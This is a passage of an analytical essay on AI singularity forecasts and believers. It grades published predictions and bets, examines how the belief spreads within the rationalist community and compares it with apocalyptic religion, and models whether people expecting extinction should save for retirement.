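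He has also underestimated AI. In 2016 he bet thousands of dollars that the Go program AlphaGo would not win its match against the champion Lee Sedol, and lost, as he recalled in a comment on a blog post by the economist Bryan Caplan (2017).

### "What 2026 Looks Like"

The believers' best-known success is a year-by-year scenario for 2022 to 2026 that Kokotajlo published in August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT came out. *Evaluating “What 2026 Looks Like” So Far* (2025) graded 35 of its predictions for the first three years. Once an addition error in the published totals is corrected, 19 were right, nine were ambiguous or partly right, and seven were wrong. The share that were right fell each year, from seven of nine for 2022 to five of ten for 2023 and seven of 16 for 2024.

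One person graded the predictions in about an hour, relying mostly on intuition and counting statements as loose as "the hype is building". Some of the correct predictions were much more specific. Kokotajlo put the largest training run of 2024 at about 5 × 10²⁵ operations, and a reader pointed to a real one of about 3 × 10²⁵. For 2025, he wrote that companies would care less about making models bigger and more about running them for longer before they answered, which is a fair description of what happened.

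Collier (2026), in *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*, went through Kokotajlo's scenario with him. Kokotajlo had expected new factories to ease the chip shortage in 2024, but it got worse. He had also expected AI propaganda to split the internet into ideological camps, and AI agents to come from training language models on games such as Diplomacy. He underestimated the popularity of chatbots, predicting hundreds of millions of regular users in 2026 when the real figure is above a billion. Scott Alexander wrote "He got it all right" in *Introducing AI 2027*, but then listed exceptions, including US limits on chip exports, which came in 2022 instead of 2024.

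Kokotajlo told Collier that he never meant every detail as a confident prediction, since a full story is bound to go wrong somewhere, and that he got lucky with the exact years. People also talk about this scenario because it did well, so its record probably makes scenario-writing look more reliable than it is. The scenario was still impressive for 2021, but it included no effect of AI on economic growth by 2026, so its success is little evidence that Kokotajlo can predict an intelligence explosion.

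Sceptics' failed predictions are often harder to grade. The most famous example is Gary Marcus's 2022 essay "Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall", and Williams lists confident talk of such a wall among the things a responsible sceptic should avoid. The title gives no date or measure of progress, so Marcus could always say the wall is still ahead. But anyone who took it as a guide to the next four years would have been badly misled.

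In August, *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) checked its author's ten predictions about what AI would not do that year. One, held with 80% confidence, was that no AI would play a video game like Pokémon as well as a typical ten-year-old without special help. Claude Opus 4.7 finished one Pokémon game in May, after months of play, and a newer Claude model finished another in June in about 50 hours. Predictions held with 80% confidence should fail one time in five, so a single failure is consistent with that confidence.

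### The 2022 tournament

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament is stronger evidence than any of these, because its organisers chose the questions before anyone knew the answers. The Forecasting Research Institute ran it from June to October 2022 with 169 people, about half of them superforecasters and the rest specialists in subjects such as AI, climate change, nuclear weapons and pandemics. According to *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), participants first made forecasts alone, then superforecasters discussed theirs with other superforecasters, and experts with other experts. The organisers then combined the two kinds of group, and participants debated again and submitted new forecasts. Most people spent dozens of hours on the tournament.

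By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate overall. The most and least accurate groups were only 0.18 standard deviations apart, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

On AI, both groups expected too little, and the superforecasters were further off.

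| What happened | Experts' probability | Superforecasters' probability |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH, a set of competition problems | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU, multiple-choice questions in many subjects | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
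| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

In July 2025, AI reached the gold-medal standard at the Olympiad, the leading mathematics competition for school students. One surprise with a forecast probability of 2.3% could be bad luck. Four outcomes with an average probability under 10% are harder to attribute to luck, though they aren't four separate failures, because the same advance in language models led to all of them.

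The experts, who did better than the superforecasters on AI, did worse on climate technology. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, the superforecasters expected $4.50, and it cost $7.50. The experts' forecast of how much carbon dioxide would be captured directly from the air was 60 times too high, and the superforecasters' was 32 times too high. Perhaps the experts did better on AI because they expected technology in general to move fast, not because they understood AI especially well.

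Individual forecasters also failed to beat two simple rules, one that assumed no change and one that extended the current trend. This is mildly encouraging for people who extrapolate METR's time horizons. However, the rules did well partly because many questions were about slow-moving quantities or rare events that didn't happen, and AI progress since 2022 resembles neither.

Williams cites the 2.3% as a sign that believers have the better record on capabilities, and it does count against confident sceptics. But the experts who beat the superforecasters on AI were hardly believers in an imminent singularity. They gave only a 9% chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by 2030 that AGI exists, while the superforecasters gave 1%. That question is still open.

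The institute also compared people's accuracy on the 38 short-term questions with their views on long-term risk, and the correlations were all close to zero. People who had done well were about as worried about extinction as people who had done badly, so the tournament gives no basis for deciding whose p(doom) to trust.

### Yudkowsky and Christiano on the Olympiad

Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano had given odds on the same Olympiad result during an argument in November 2021, and their exchange shows that even a clear outcome can settle little. Christiano (2022) recorded the terms in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*. They were forecasting whether an AI built before the contest could win gold in any year from 2022 to 2025, under the contest's time limits. Christiano gave it 8%, and Yudkowsky at least 16%. The forecasting site Metaculus then had a similar question at about 8%.

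In July 2025 OpenAI and Google each announced a gold-level score at the International Mathematical Olympiad. *OpenAI Claims IMO Gold Medal* describes the conditions as two sessions of four and a half hours, with no tools or internet and with proofs written in ordinary language. A prediction market on the question resolved to yes, and Christiano agreed with the resolution.

Yudkowsky had given an AI winning gold a 16% chance, twice Christiano's 8%. Under the usual rule for updating beliefs, someone who had trusted the two men equally should now trust Yudkowsky twice as much as Christiano. If no AI had won gold, that person should have trusted Christiano only about 1.1 times as much as Yudkowsky, because the two had given that result similar probabilities, 92% and 84%. Christiano first endorsed this scoring, then backed away from recommending it because neither of them had thought carefully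 about the question. Yudkowsky's figure had also implied that gold was unlikely.

Christiano also forecast a 4% chance that an AI would solve the hardest problem, usually the sixth. Willison (2025), in *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard*, notes that both companies' systems solved problems one to five but not the sixth. This forecast therefore did better than his forecast about gold.

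Christiano had also written in advance that a gold medal would raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to perhaps 40%, and of a hard takeoff from 30% to 50%. But he thought it would be little evidence on the main disagreement between the two men, whether progress is smooth in crowded fields. Companies had invested little in AI that proves theorems, so a jump there was compatible with his view. The two had looked for a better test but couldn't find a clear disagreement that would be settled before what Christiano called "the end of days".

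### Grading "AI 2027"

"AI 2027" contains many predictions with dates and numbers, and Lifland and Kokotajlo, who co-wrote it, have started to grade them. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), they compared the speed of progress on each measure with the speed in the scenario. In February they found that progress was at about 65% of the predicted pace. In July, with more data, they raised this to about 75%.

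Results varied widely around the average. The scenario predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of software repair, would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but the actual best score was 74.5%. OpenAI's annual revenue rate reached about $20 billion, compared with the scenario's $18 billion. METR's 80% time horizon grew at 1.04 times the pace of a central forecast from the authors' April 2025 model, but at only 0.66 times the pace of the curve they had published, which contained an error. Counting every prediction equally, instead of averaging within categories first, would have raised the February figure from 65% to 75% or more.

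In the scenario, the transition from fully automated coding to superintelligence takes up most of 2027. At 65% of the scenario's pace, it would run from late 2027 to mid-2029, and at 75%, from roughly August 2027 to the end of 2028. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo moved their own estimate later, to between mid-2028 and mid-2030, because they expected computing power and research staff to grow more slowly in future. The acceleration that METR has since found at Anthropic could bring the dates closer again.

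The authors graded their own work, so their results should be treated with caution, but an outsider's were similar. In April 2026, *AI 2027 Tracker* rated 27 of 53 predictions as confirmed, ahead of schedule or on track. Four were behind, 13 were only starting to show and nine couldn't be tested yet. The tracker's author thought that risks were arriving before the capabilities meant to produce them, citing Claude Mythos Preview, which found thousands of unknown software flaws about a year before a model does in the scenario.

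*Situational Awareness* (2026) is a scorecard for the 2024 essay of the same name, which predicted AGI by 2027. It lists three major predictions as on track, one (that open-source models would fade) as clearly wrong, two as open, and two as too early to judge.

All these grades cover the least controversial part of the scenario. Many people who reject "AI 2027" would have agreed that coding agents would improve quickly in 2025. The disputed claims are about what happens after AI takes over AI research, so nobody can grade them yet.

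### Forecasts for 2025

The same limitation applies to a survey in which 421 people, most of them junior AI professionals, forecast what would happen in 2025. Epoch AI analysed the results.

| Measure at the end of 2025 | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, machine learning research problems (human experts = 1) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified, software repair | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench, cybersecurity problems | 62% | 82% |
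| OSWorld, simple computer tasks | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics | 40% | 40.7% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who name technology as the country's top problem | 2% | 0.6% |

The group did well on most of the tests but overestimated public concern. It also badly underestimated revenue, even though its members were unusually optimistic about AI progress. Part of the revenue error came from the survey, which gave an outdated starting figure of $4.7 billion when the true figure was about $6.4 billion. But many respondents expected revenue to double or triple, and even tripling the correct figure would have given only $19.2 billion.

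Half of the forecasters expected that by 2030 AI would do every task better and more cheaply than people. Their forecasts over one year were about as accurate as those of the half who gave later dates, so accuracy over a year is weak evidence of which group is right about the singularity.

### Bets on growth and survival

The claims about transformation and catastrophe have almost no track record, but some people have bet on them, which requires naming a date. *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026) sets out the terms of the most precise bet. In August 2026 the philosopher William MacAskill and two others staked $60,000 on explosive growth in the United States by the end of 2033. The economist Benjamin Moll and a partner staked $240,000 against it. MacAskill's side wins if inflation-adjusted output per person is ever at least 15% above the highest level it had reached up to a year earlier.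 The comparison uses the previous peak so that a rebound from a recession doesn't count. Only humans count toward the population.

At those stakes, MacAskill's side breaks even if the chance of such growth is 20%. They may well believe the chance is higher, since their winnings would be worth less to them in a booming economy and nothing if AI had killed everyone. Caplan's *My Feast-or-Famine AI Bet with Holden Karnofsky* describes a looser bet on dramatic economic change, which runs to the end of 2044 with Caplan as the judge.

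Someone who bets on extinction can't collect after winning, so the optimist pays first and the pessimist can spend the money in the meantime. In January 2017, Caplan gave Yudkowsky $100. Yudkowsky must pay back $200, adjusted for inflation, if unaligned AI has not ended the world before 1 January 2030. Caplan reports in *Another End-of-the-World Bet* that he later made the same kind of bet with Greg Colbourn, for $250 up front and $500 in 2030.

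Doubling money in 13 years takes a return of about 5.5% a year after inflation, and Caplan called the bet mainly a wager that interest rates would stay below that. A bank loan would also go unpaid if the world ended, so a pessimist who can borrow at less than 5.5% above inflation would do better with the loan, however sure he is of doom. The terms are therefore weak evidence of what either man believes. Yudkowsky added that the bet didn't necessarily reflect a strong view. He said he wanted Caplan's luck on the side of human survival, because Caplan had never lost a public bet and he himself kept losing them.

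*I bet Greg Colbourn 10 k€ that AI will not kill us* describes Colbourn's other bet. In 2024, the optimist paid €10,000 to PauseAI, a campaign that Colbourn supports. If Colbourn or any of his heirs are alive at the end of 2027, they owe €20,000, again adjusted for inflation. This is like borrowing at about 20% a year, which would be far too expensive for most people, so this bet is more revealing than the first. But Colbourn may have accepted because he thought the campaign needed the money early, rather than because he thought extinction by 2027 was likely.

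Caplan wins if any biological humans are still living on the Earth's surface in 2030, even if AI has taken permanent control of everything else. His winning would be modest evidence against the believers. It would favor Caplan two to one over someone who had given extinction by 2030 a 50% chance, the same ratio by which the Olympiad result favored Yudkowsky over Christiano, but it would barely count against someone who had given extinction a 5% chance.

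## How the belief spreads and holds within the community

Hardly anyone has the time or the data to work out alone when AI will automate its own research, so believers and sceptics both rely on people they trust. Explaining how the belief spreads helps readers judge how much weight to give the agreement of so many clever people. It can't show whether the belief is true, because people also learn true things from their friends.

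### From the Sequences to a job in AI safety

Many members start by reading Yudkowsky's Sequences. Readers who find the lessons useful have some reason to take his warnings about AI seriously too, though his skill at explaining probability is weak evidence that he can forecast technology well.

The community also teaches that mainstream experts are often wrong, which makes expert disagreement a weaker reason for doubt. In *Why Are There So Many Rationalist Cults?* (2025), Ozy Brennan quotes the AI researcher Jessica Taylor on the result: "They do outsource their thinking to others, but not to the typical authorities." This has sometimes worked well. Brennan, who is a rationalist, credits the community with correct views on Covid while others were still saying that masks didn't work.

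Members also learn to say "30%" where other people would say "maybe". This makes it easier to change their minds, since going from 30% to 20% is not embarrassing. It also helps the belief survive contrary evidence. Someone who cuts their estimate of the chance of extinction from 40% to 10% has changed their view a lot, but may still think a 10% chance that everyone dies is reason enough to work on nothing else. *From Paperclips to Bombs*, a study of LessWrong, borrows the term "possibilistic thinking" for reasoning that starts from how bad an outcome would be rather than how likely it is.

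The best-known academic study of how people go from reading about AI safety to working on it is by Shazeda Ahmed and four colleagues at Princeton CITP. Ahmed said in the Overthink episode *AI Safety with Shazeda Ahmed* that they began the study in 2022 with the FTX Future Fund, the charity of the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried. Most of the people they found working on AI safety had studied computing, engineering, statistics or mathematics, and some had studied philosophy or physics. Many had read the same few books, such as Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence*.

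*Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (2024) analysed four ways the community produces and passes on ideas: web forums and career advice, AI forecasting, research papers, and prize competitions. It concluded that several overlapping groups had merged into one "epistemic community", whose recruiting and research reinforce each other. Members post research on forums without peer review, and others quickly build on it because the subject feels urgent.

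The description is useful, but the study has no comparison group. Economists also share textbooks, employers and friends, and they circulate papers long before peer review. The features Ahmed's team describes could therefore help a true belief spread as easily as a false one. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) treats the study as a warning about intellectual monoculture and proposes that researchers publish their materials so that outsiders can challenge them.

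*Now what why field builders need more skin in the game* describes a newcomer who reasons that recruiting two similar people would multiply their impact, and points out that if everyone did this, nobody would do the actual research. Recruits may also learn the conclusions before the arguments. *Ideas for improving epistemics in AI safety outreach* warns that some people skim the texts for a reading group, or notice that they are confused, but come away believing the conclusions anyway.

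Selection can concentrate believers in a workplace without changing anyone's mind. If 5% of AI researchers expected superintelligence within five years, and they were 20 times as likely as their colleagues to take a job in AI safety, they would hold about 51% of those jobs. Many such jobs are in the San Francisco Bay Area, so believers also tend to live near one another.

A person whose employer, housemates and partner all expect a singularity risks more by doubting it than someone who only reads about it. Some people stay for the company. In *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*, Ahmed told Hendrix (2024) that she had met people wearing effective altruism clothing who said they liked the community but didn't agree with all its ideas. Those who lose interest altogether may stop answering surveys, which would make the remaining members look more united.

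### Twelve opinions from two forecasts

Suppose two forecasters study the evidence, and one expects superintelligence in 2028 and the other in 2036. Their average is 2032. Ten people who haven't studied the evidence then copy them, seven choosing 2028 and three choosing 2036. A survey of all twelve would give an average between 2030 and 2031, so copying alone has moved the average more than a year earlier.

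Copying also makes the average look far more reliable than it is. If careful forecasts are typically wrong by six years and their errors are unrelated, the average of twelve such forecasts would typically be wrong by about 1.7 years. The average in this example would typically be wrong by about 4.5 years, because only two people looked at the evidence and one of their forecasts counts twice as much as the other.

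Deferring to a good forecaster is often sensible. A programmer who has read Kokotajlo's 2021 scenario may do better by adopting his dates than by guessing, but it is a mistake to then count the programmer as a second, independent source. Surveys could reduce this problem by asking people what they would think if they ignored everyone else's opinion. The interviewer for *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024) did roughly this by asking 17 experts to answer from their own model of the world.

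Forecasts can also be linked without copying if the forecasters rely on the same data. In November 2026 Mowshowitz collected new predictions from the AI Futures Project, Paul Christiano and others after METR's report on Anthropic. They interpreted the report for themselves, so their agreement gives some support to the interpretation, but it doesn't show that METR's data are accurate.

Williams argues that the belief deserves serious attention partly because many smart, well-informed people hold it, including AI pioneers and people with impressive forecasting records. That is a fair reason to listen to them, but how much their agreement should persuade others depends on how many of them reached the conclusion independently, and readers can't tell that from a list of names.

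### How much members disagree

Events outside the community seem to affect what members write, which suggests that they do not only repeat one another. *From Paperclips to Bombs* analysed 884 LessWrong posts about AI risk and alignment from the year before and the year after ChatGPT's release. A program compared each post with 32 sample sentences about abstract dangers, such as nanobots turning all matter into paperclips, and 32 about tangible ones, such as criminals misusing a chatbot. After the release, posts moved towards tangible dangers. Most authors wrote about both kinds, so the forum had not split into camps.

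The shift may be smaller than it looks. At least one of the sample sentences about tangible dangers mentions ChatGPT, which no post could have done before the product existed. People can also write more about misuse without worrying less about extinction.

LessWrong's voting system gives more weight to votes from users whose earlier posts were popular. The study presents this as a way to reward careful argument, but it could also favour established opinions. Dean Valentine (2026), by contrast, argues in *Cold Takes* that people who agree with the leading writers stay quiet, while anyone who wants to join in needs something new to say. As a result, he says, the forum displays a wider range of views than its best-informed members hold. If he is right, visitors may underestimate how much LessWrong's members agree.

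Outsiders more often accuse the field's researchers of talking mainly to one another. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* argues that researchers worried about existential risk built their own intellectual ecosystem, and may have lost some of academia's strengths along with its problems. A reader countered in a comment at Transformer that most researchers from MATS, a training programme in AI safety, publish at mainstream conferences, and that the people behind "AI 2027" had worked closely with those behind "AI as Normal Technology".

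### The comparison with apocalyptic religion

The scholar Robert Geraci made the fullest comparison with religion in his 2010 book *Apocalyptic AI*. He compared the writings of Moravec, Kurzweil and others with ancient Jewish and Christian texts about the end of the world. Both groups of writers describe the present world as something to escape, expect a perfect one to replace it, and promise new bodies, resurrected in the older texts and digital in the newer ones.

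This fits Kurzweil well, but it fits Yudkowsky less well because he now expects extinction unless people stop building AI. Both, however, have an all-or-nothing picture of the future, which worries some insiders too. Anna Salamon, who directs the Center for Applied Rationality, a rationalist training organisation, has said that this outlook is already partway to the dynamics of a doomsday cult.

The anthropologist Beth Singler focused on Roko's basilisk, a thought experiment that a LessWrong user called Roko posted in 2010. In it, an otherwise benevolent future AI punishes people who knew it might exist but did not help to build it. Yudkowsky deleted the post and banned the topic for five years, which made it famous. Singler compared the idea to Pascal's wager, the argument that one should believe in God because the possible punishment for not believing is infinite. *Existential Conversations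 with Large Language Models* (2024) describes such thought experiments as "implicitly religious", citing her work. However, few members seem to have taken the basilisk seriously, so it does little to explain why people expect a singularity.

In some ways, the community does not resemble a religious movement. Members have no revelation to defend, and they openly reject some of their founder's predictions. They give probabilities, revise them in both directions and bet money on them. Most importantly, some parts of the belief, such as the returns to research, can be measured, although the estimates are still poor.

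Resembling a religion doesn't make a belief false. In 1945 physicists warned that a new invention could destroy civilisation. They too were a small group who had understood the danger before almost anyone else, and they were right about what the bombs could do. A true warning about the end of the world would probably sound much like a false one. The resemblance is still a reason to check the evidence carefully, because people may find such stories compelling even when it is weak.

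### "When Prophecy Fails"

People who compare the belief to a cult often predict that its followers will hold it more strongly when the dates they predicted pass without a singularity. That expectation comes largely from *When Prophecy Fails*, a 1956 book by the psychologists Leon Festinger, Henry Riecken and Stanley Schachter. They studied the followers of Dorothy Martin, who predicted a great flood for 21 December 1954 and a rescue by flying saucers. According to the book, when neither came, the group became more committed and began to seek converts. The psychologists attributed this to cognitive dissonance, the discomfort of holding a belief that clashes with the facts. People might ease that discomfort by persuading others to share the belief.

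In 2025 Thomas Kelly challenged this account using newly unsealed archives. He found that the group had sought converts well before the date, and that afterwards Martin recanted, the recruiting stopped and the group dissolved. The researchers had also interfered, and Riecken, who posed as a spiritual authority, later admitted that he had "precipitated" the climax. Martin later led other spiritual groups, but the case no longer supports the idea that a failed prophecy usually strengthens belief. Evidence for cognitive dissonance in general comes from many other experiments.

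Singularity believers have a mixed record. Yudkowsky disowned his early dates but still expected superintelligence. Kokotajlo wrote in 2025 that he had lengthened his timelines by about a year over the previous year. One LessWrong user had expected superintelligence between 2035 and 2045, moved away from that forecast by 2018 because nothing like ChatGPT existed, and returned to it once such a system did exist.

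Sarma and colleagues describe a subtler way for a belief to survive, the "moving horizon", in which forecasters place AGI about 15 to 25 years away no matter when they are asked. The evidence is a small dataset. The LessWrong censuses fit the pattern only partly, because the median singularity was 69 years away in 2011 and 16 years away in 2024. The AI Futures Project's recent forecasts don't fit at all, because Kokotajlo's median date for an Automated Coder went from nearly four years away in January 2026 to 15 months away by August.

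### Do people update in only one direction?

Tadepalli calls reactions to new evidence "suspiciously asymmetric", meaning that people shorten their timelines more readily than they lengthen them. After METR's November report, some people posted that the results made them feel physically ill.

One defence of the belief is that AI progress has been faster than people expected. Benjamin Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with the previous 18 months of progress. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders slightly overestimated it. People whose forecasts were too slow ought to shorten their timelines. But if they can already tell that next year's news will shorten them again, they should shorten them further now.

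Unbiased forecasters can also look biased because good reasons to shorten a timeline often arrive suddenly, while reasons to lengthen it build up slowly. Suppose someone gives superintelligence a 40% chance of arriving by 2030, and there is a 10% chance that next month will bring news that should raise this estimate to 58%. If that news doesn't come, the estimate should fall to 38%, since 0.1 × 58% + 0.9 × 38% = 40%. People would be much more likely to notice and post about the 18-point rise than the two-point drop.

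The charge of one-sided updating would be right about people who sharply raise their probability of a near singularity but skip the small reductions. Forecasters could test themselves by publishing an estimate every month, even when it has barely changed. The AI Futures Project lengthened its timelines around the end of 2025, so its members, at least, have moved in both directions.

### Why some groups became cult-like

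Brennan's essay is about perhaps half a dozen small groups in the community that developed very strange beliefs. Some of these groups badly hurt people. Brennan interviewed ten people connected with groups such as Leverage Research, a research organisation where some staff came to believe in demons, and the Zizians, whom reports have linked to six violent deaths. The interviewees included Brennan's former partners and clients, so the account is less detached than most journalism, though Brennan also reports unusual access and honesty.

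Brennan partly blames the Sequences for seeming to promise that readers could think their way out of their problems and join an elite that shapes humanity's future. Some newcomers arrive wanting an authority to perfect them and give them a role. Ordinary work can seem pointless to people who believe extinction is imminent, but many of them lack the skills for AI safety jobs, so they may join any project that claims to help.

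Rationalists also admire people who take ideas seriously, which means acting on whatever an argument implies. This is dangerous when the argument is wrong. Most of Brennan's interviewees insisted that their groups' beliefs had caused the harm and were not just excuses for a manipulative leader.

How members spent their days seems to have mattered a great deal to a group's health. At Leverage, teams with practical goals, such as launching a cryptocurrency, stayed healthier than teams that spent ten hours at a time analysing one another's minds. Mike Blume was depressed and unemployed when he joined Benton House, an early rationalist group house, and he believed that the future of the universe depended on his getting out of bed. He learned to program, and now has an ordinary job and donates to charity. His case suggests that the belief alone doesn't make a group dangerous.

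Brennan's essay gives no rate for other subcultures, so it can't show that rationalists form such groups unusually often. One interviewee thought they were only "more interestingly dysfunctional". But the essay's account of isolation applies well beyond cults. Someone who meets four believers and no critics can easily conclude that everyone agrees. Brennan advises checking the argument oneself, or asking an outsider whom nobody in the circle introduced. Brennan also recommends trusting long, abstract chains of reasoning less, especially when they conclude that nothing else matters. The case for an imminent and deadly singularity is such a chain, although there is now direct evidence for its first step.

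### What would count against the belief

In June 2025 the LessWrong post "Consider chilling out in 2028" asked members of the community to agree that, if the world still looked much the same in 2028, they would stop and ask what had caused their fixation on doom. Its author suspected that much of it came from old emotional distress rather than evidence, and that frightening ideas spread because they were frightening.

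Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, replied that most people he knew with fairly short timelines thought 2032 to 2037 was the most likely period, so an uneventful 2028 would contradict few of their forecasts. The post's author was surprised because they had heard almost entirely about the next few years. Another reader blamed publicity, noting that "AI 2027" had its own website and a video while longer forecasts had neither. Habryka agreed that very short timelines received too much coverage, but thought this made some sense because those are the futures that require action now.

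His reply was fair to the members he described, but it also shows how hard the belief is to test. Members' predicted dates range from 2027 to 2037, so the community can keep the belief even if its most prominent forecast fails. Forecasters therefore need a separate test for each claim.

- **Automation of AI research.** The AI Futures Project expects a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 unless someone deliberately slows development. If none exists by the end of 2028, that will count heavily against its methods. Someone who had given such a system an 80% chance by then should lose ground, by four to one, to someone who had given it 20%.
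- **Superintelligence soon afterwards.** Valentine thinks Top-Expert-Dominating AI will probably arrive within three years, but gives it only about 20% by the end of 2027. Missing the earlier date would barely count against him, while reaching the end of 2029 without it would. A stronger test of the feedback loop would be two years of fully automated AI research with no further acceleration.
- **Rapid transformation.** MacAskill and his partners have bet on explosive growth in the United States by the end of 2033. If it hasn't come by then, the claim will look much weaker, especially if highly capable AI has already existed for several years.
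- **Danger.** No date will do here, because a delay says little about how a superintelligence would behave. Earlier evidence could come from independent auditors, if they found that increasingly capable models were safe because of their training and not, as METR judged in October 2026, mainly because of their limits.

A deliberate pause would complicate the first three tests. Forecasters can keep it from excusing any missed prediction by saying beforehand how much extra time they would allow, such as six months for a six-month pause.

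## Effects on money, family and health

People who believe a singularity is imminent have to decide whether to pay into a pension or have a child long before they can know whether they are right. There is little good evidence about how they decide, and no published study appears to measure whether expecting a singularity soon changes people's saving or their plans for children. Surveys cover related subjects, such as the fear of losing a job to AI. A few public figures have described their own choices, and many more people have done so anonymously on forums, where the people whose lives have changed most are probably the most likely to post.

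### What surveys show about saving

The best measurements are in the Federal Reserve Bank of Boston's *How Concerns about Artificial Intelligence and Affordability Have Affected Workers’ Expectations*, which uses responses from employed household heads in a national US survey from December 2024 and December 2025. The share who expected to save a smaller part of their earnings in the following year rose from 11% to 21%. In the later survey, about 10% of workers feared losing their own job to AI. Across both years, after adjusting for income, age and other differences, workers with this fear were about 8 percentage points more likely than the rest to expect to save less.

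Economists would normally predict that workers worried about AI would save more, because people who may lose their income have a reason to put money aside. The Boston economists suggest that some worried workers were already short of money. In the 2025 data, being unable to afford the previous year's goods and services mattered about twice as much as worry about AI. These findings don't concern extinction or superintelligence, and workers who expect to save less may not do so.

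Giving people a date for AI's arrival may also do little to change their expectations. In March 2024 the political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang surveyed 2,440 US adults and gave randomly chosen groups different dates for the arrival of human-level AI, from two to 36 years away. UC Merced's *People Don’t Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* reports that those who read about imminent breakthroughs were not significantly more alarmed. According to ScienceBlog's *Yawning to Unemployment, Warnings About AI Taking Jobs Fall on Deaf Ears*, most people also kept their views on when automation would affect them and what the government should do. But the participants read only a short text, while some LessWrong readers have spent years on the subject, so the experiment is a poor guide to believers.

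Fear of nuclear war is a closer parallel. In 1986 the economist Joel Slemrod found that Americans tended to save less when the Doomsday Clock, which shows how close a group of scientists thinks the world is to catastrophe, was nearer midnight. Many other things changed over the decades he studied, so this is only modest evidence that fear for the world's survival reduces saving.

### Believers who save less

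Nate Soares, MIRI's president, is the clearest named case. *Ex–Google engineer Nate Soares hasn’t added to his 401(k) in a decade* (Gioino, 2026) reports that he told a podcast in October, "I do not save for retirement right now." He thinks it more likely than not that humanity has less than a decade left. The headline is weaker evidence than that statement, because Soares opened his 401(k), a US workplace pension account, at Google, which he left in 2014. Former employees generally can't pay into an old employer's plan.

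Elon Musk gives the same advice for the opposite reason. He believes AI will create so much abundance that savings "won't matter", according to Quiroz-Gutierrez in *Elon Musk says saving for retirement is irrelevant*. Musk has enough money to be wrong about this, but many US adults do not. Only 55% have an emergency fund that would cover three months' expenses, and fewer than half could pay a $2,000 bill from their savings (Fortune, 2026).

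Marketplace's *How AI true believers are preparing for an economic revolution* (2023) described some younger believers who felt there was no point in having a 401(k), saving for college or staying in it. One of its subjects, Joshua Clymer of the Center for AI Safety, had taken a gap year from Columbia University. He thought there was a high chance that AI would replace most jobs within 20 years.

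Anonymous forum posts mostly describe smaller changes. One person opted out of a workplace pension. Another had aimed to save 70% of their income and was now happy with 30% to 50%, which is still far more than most households save. A third kept saving for retirement but spent more freely on everyday life.

In November 2026, after the latest shift towards short timelines, Annapurna (2026) posted *Has anyone here stopped saving for retirement?* on LessWrong. The first two replies favoured saving, each for a different reason. One was the risk of a "permanent underclass" of people who own too little when AI takes over their work and can never catch up. The other was that someone with an 80% chance of dying within two years still needs a plan for the remaining 20%, in which they have their whole life ahead of them. Two replies can't show what members typically do, but both arguments are relevant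 to deciding whether to save.

### The retirement decision

Suppose someone thinks there is a 50% chance of extinction within ten years. A steady risk of about 6.7% a year would produce that total (mathematicians who treat the risk as continuous would put the rate at 6.9%). The person is deciding whether to spend a dollar now or invest it for 30 years at 5% a year after inflation. If they live to collect it, the dollar will have grown to

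1.05³⁰ = $4.32

The average value of saving it, counting extinction as zero, depends heavily on how long the danger lasts.

| Extinction risk | Chance of surviving 30 years | Average value of a saved dollar |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | $4.32 |
| 10% in total | 90% | $3.89 |
| 50% in the first ten years, then none | 50% | $2.16 |
| 50% in every ten years | 12.5% | $0.54 |

The 10% case is close to the one in *If AI has a '10% chance' of killing us all by 2030*, a September 2026 Irish Times column on whether to invest in a pension. At that level of risk, the argument for saving hardly changes.

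If the 50% risk repeats every decade, the money loses about 2% a year on average, because a 5% return is too small to offset the risk. But in the usual argument for doom, most of the danger comes around the arrival of superintelligence, and the risk should fall if people survive that. On this view, $2.16 is a better estimate than $0.54, and saving is still better than spending for anyone who values a dollar in retirement as much as a dollar now.

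The forum essay *Rational retirement plans* concludes that money put away for more than 20 years will return almost nothing. According to the essay, savings would be worthless if AI killed everyone, and a well-aligned superintelligence would make them nearly worthless too, because everyone could live well on very little.

That conclusion leaves out two possibilities. AI might change the economy much more slowly than the essay assumes, in which case people will need their pensions as usual. Or people might lose their wages to AI while its owners collect the gains, which would make savings vital. *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* models a version of this second possibility, in which a household's wealth determines how much AI labour it will control. Households therefore spend less today to compete for a larger share, and saving rises well above the level in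 standard models. The link between wealth and AI labour is an assumption, however, and a government could weaken it by taxing the gains and sharing them out.

The table below combines the four futures, on the assumption that a saved dollar is worth nothing after extinction or in a world of abundance, and $4.32 in an ordinary future. In the fourth, where the saver has lost their wages and has little else, the dollar is assumed to be three times as valuable as in an ordinary future, or $12.96. The factor of three is a guess.

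| Extinction | Abundance | Ordinary future | Lost wages | Value of a saved dollar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 40% | 10% | 0% | $0.43 |
| 50% | 10% | 30% | 10% | $2.59 |
| 80% | 0% | 10% | 10% | $1.73 |
| 10% | 85% | 5% | 0% | $0.22 |

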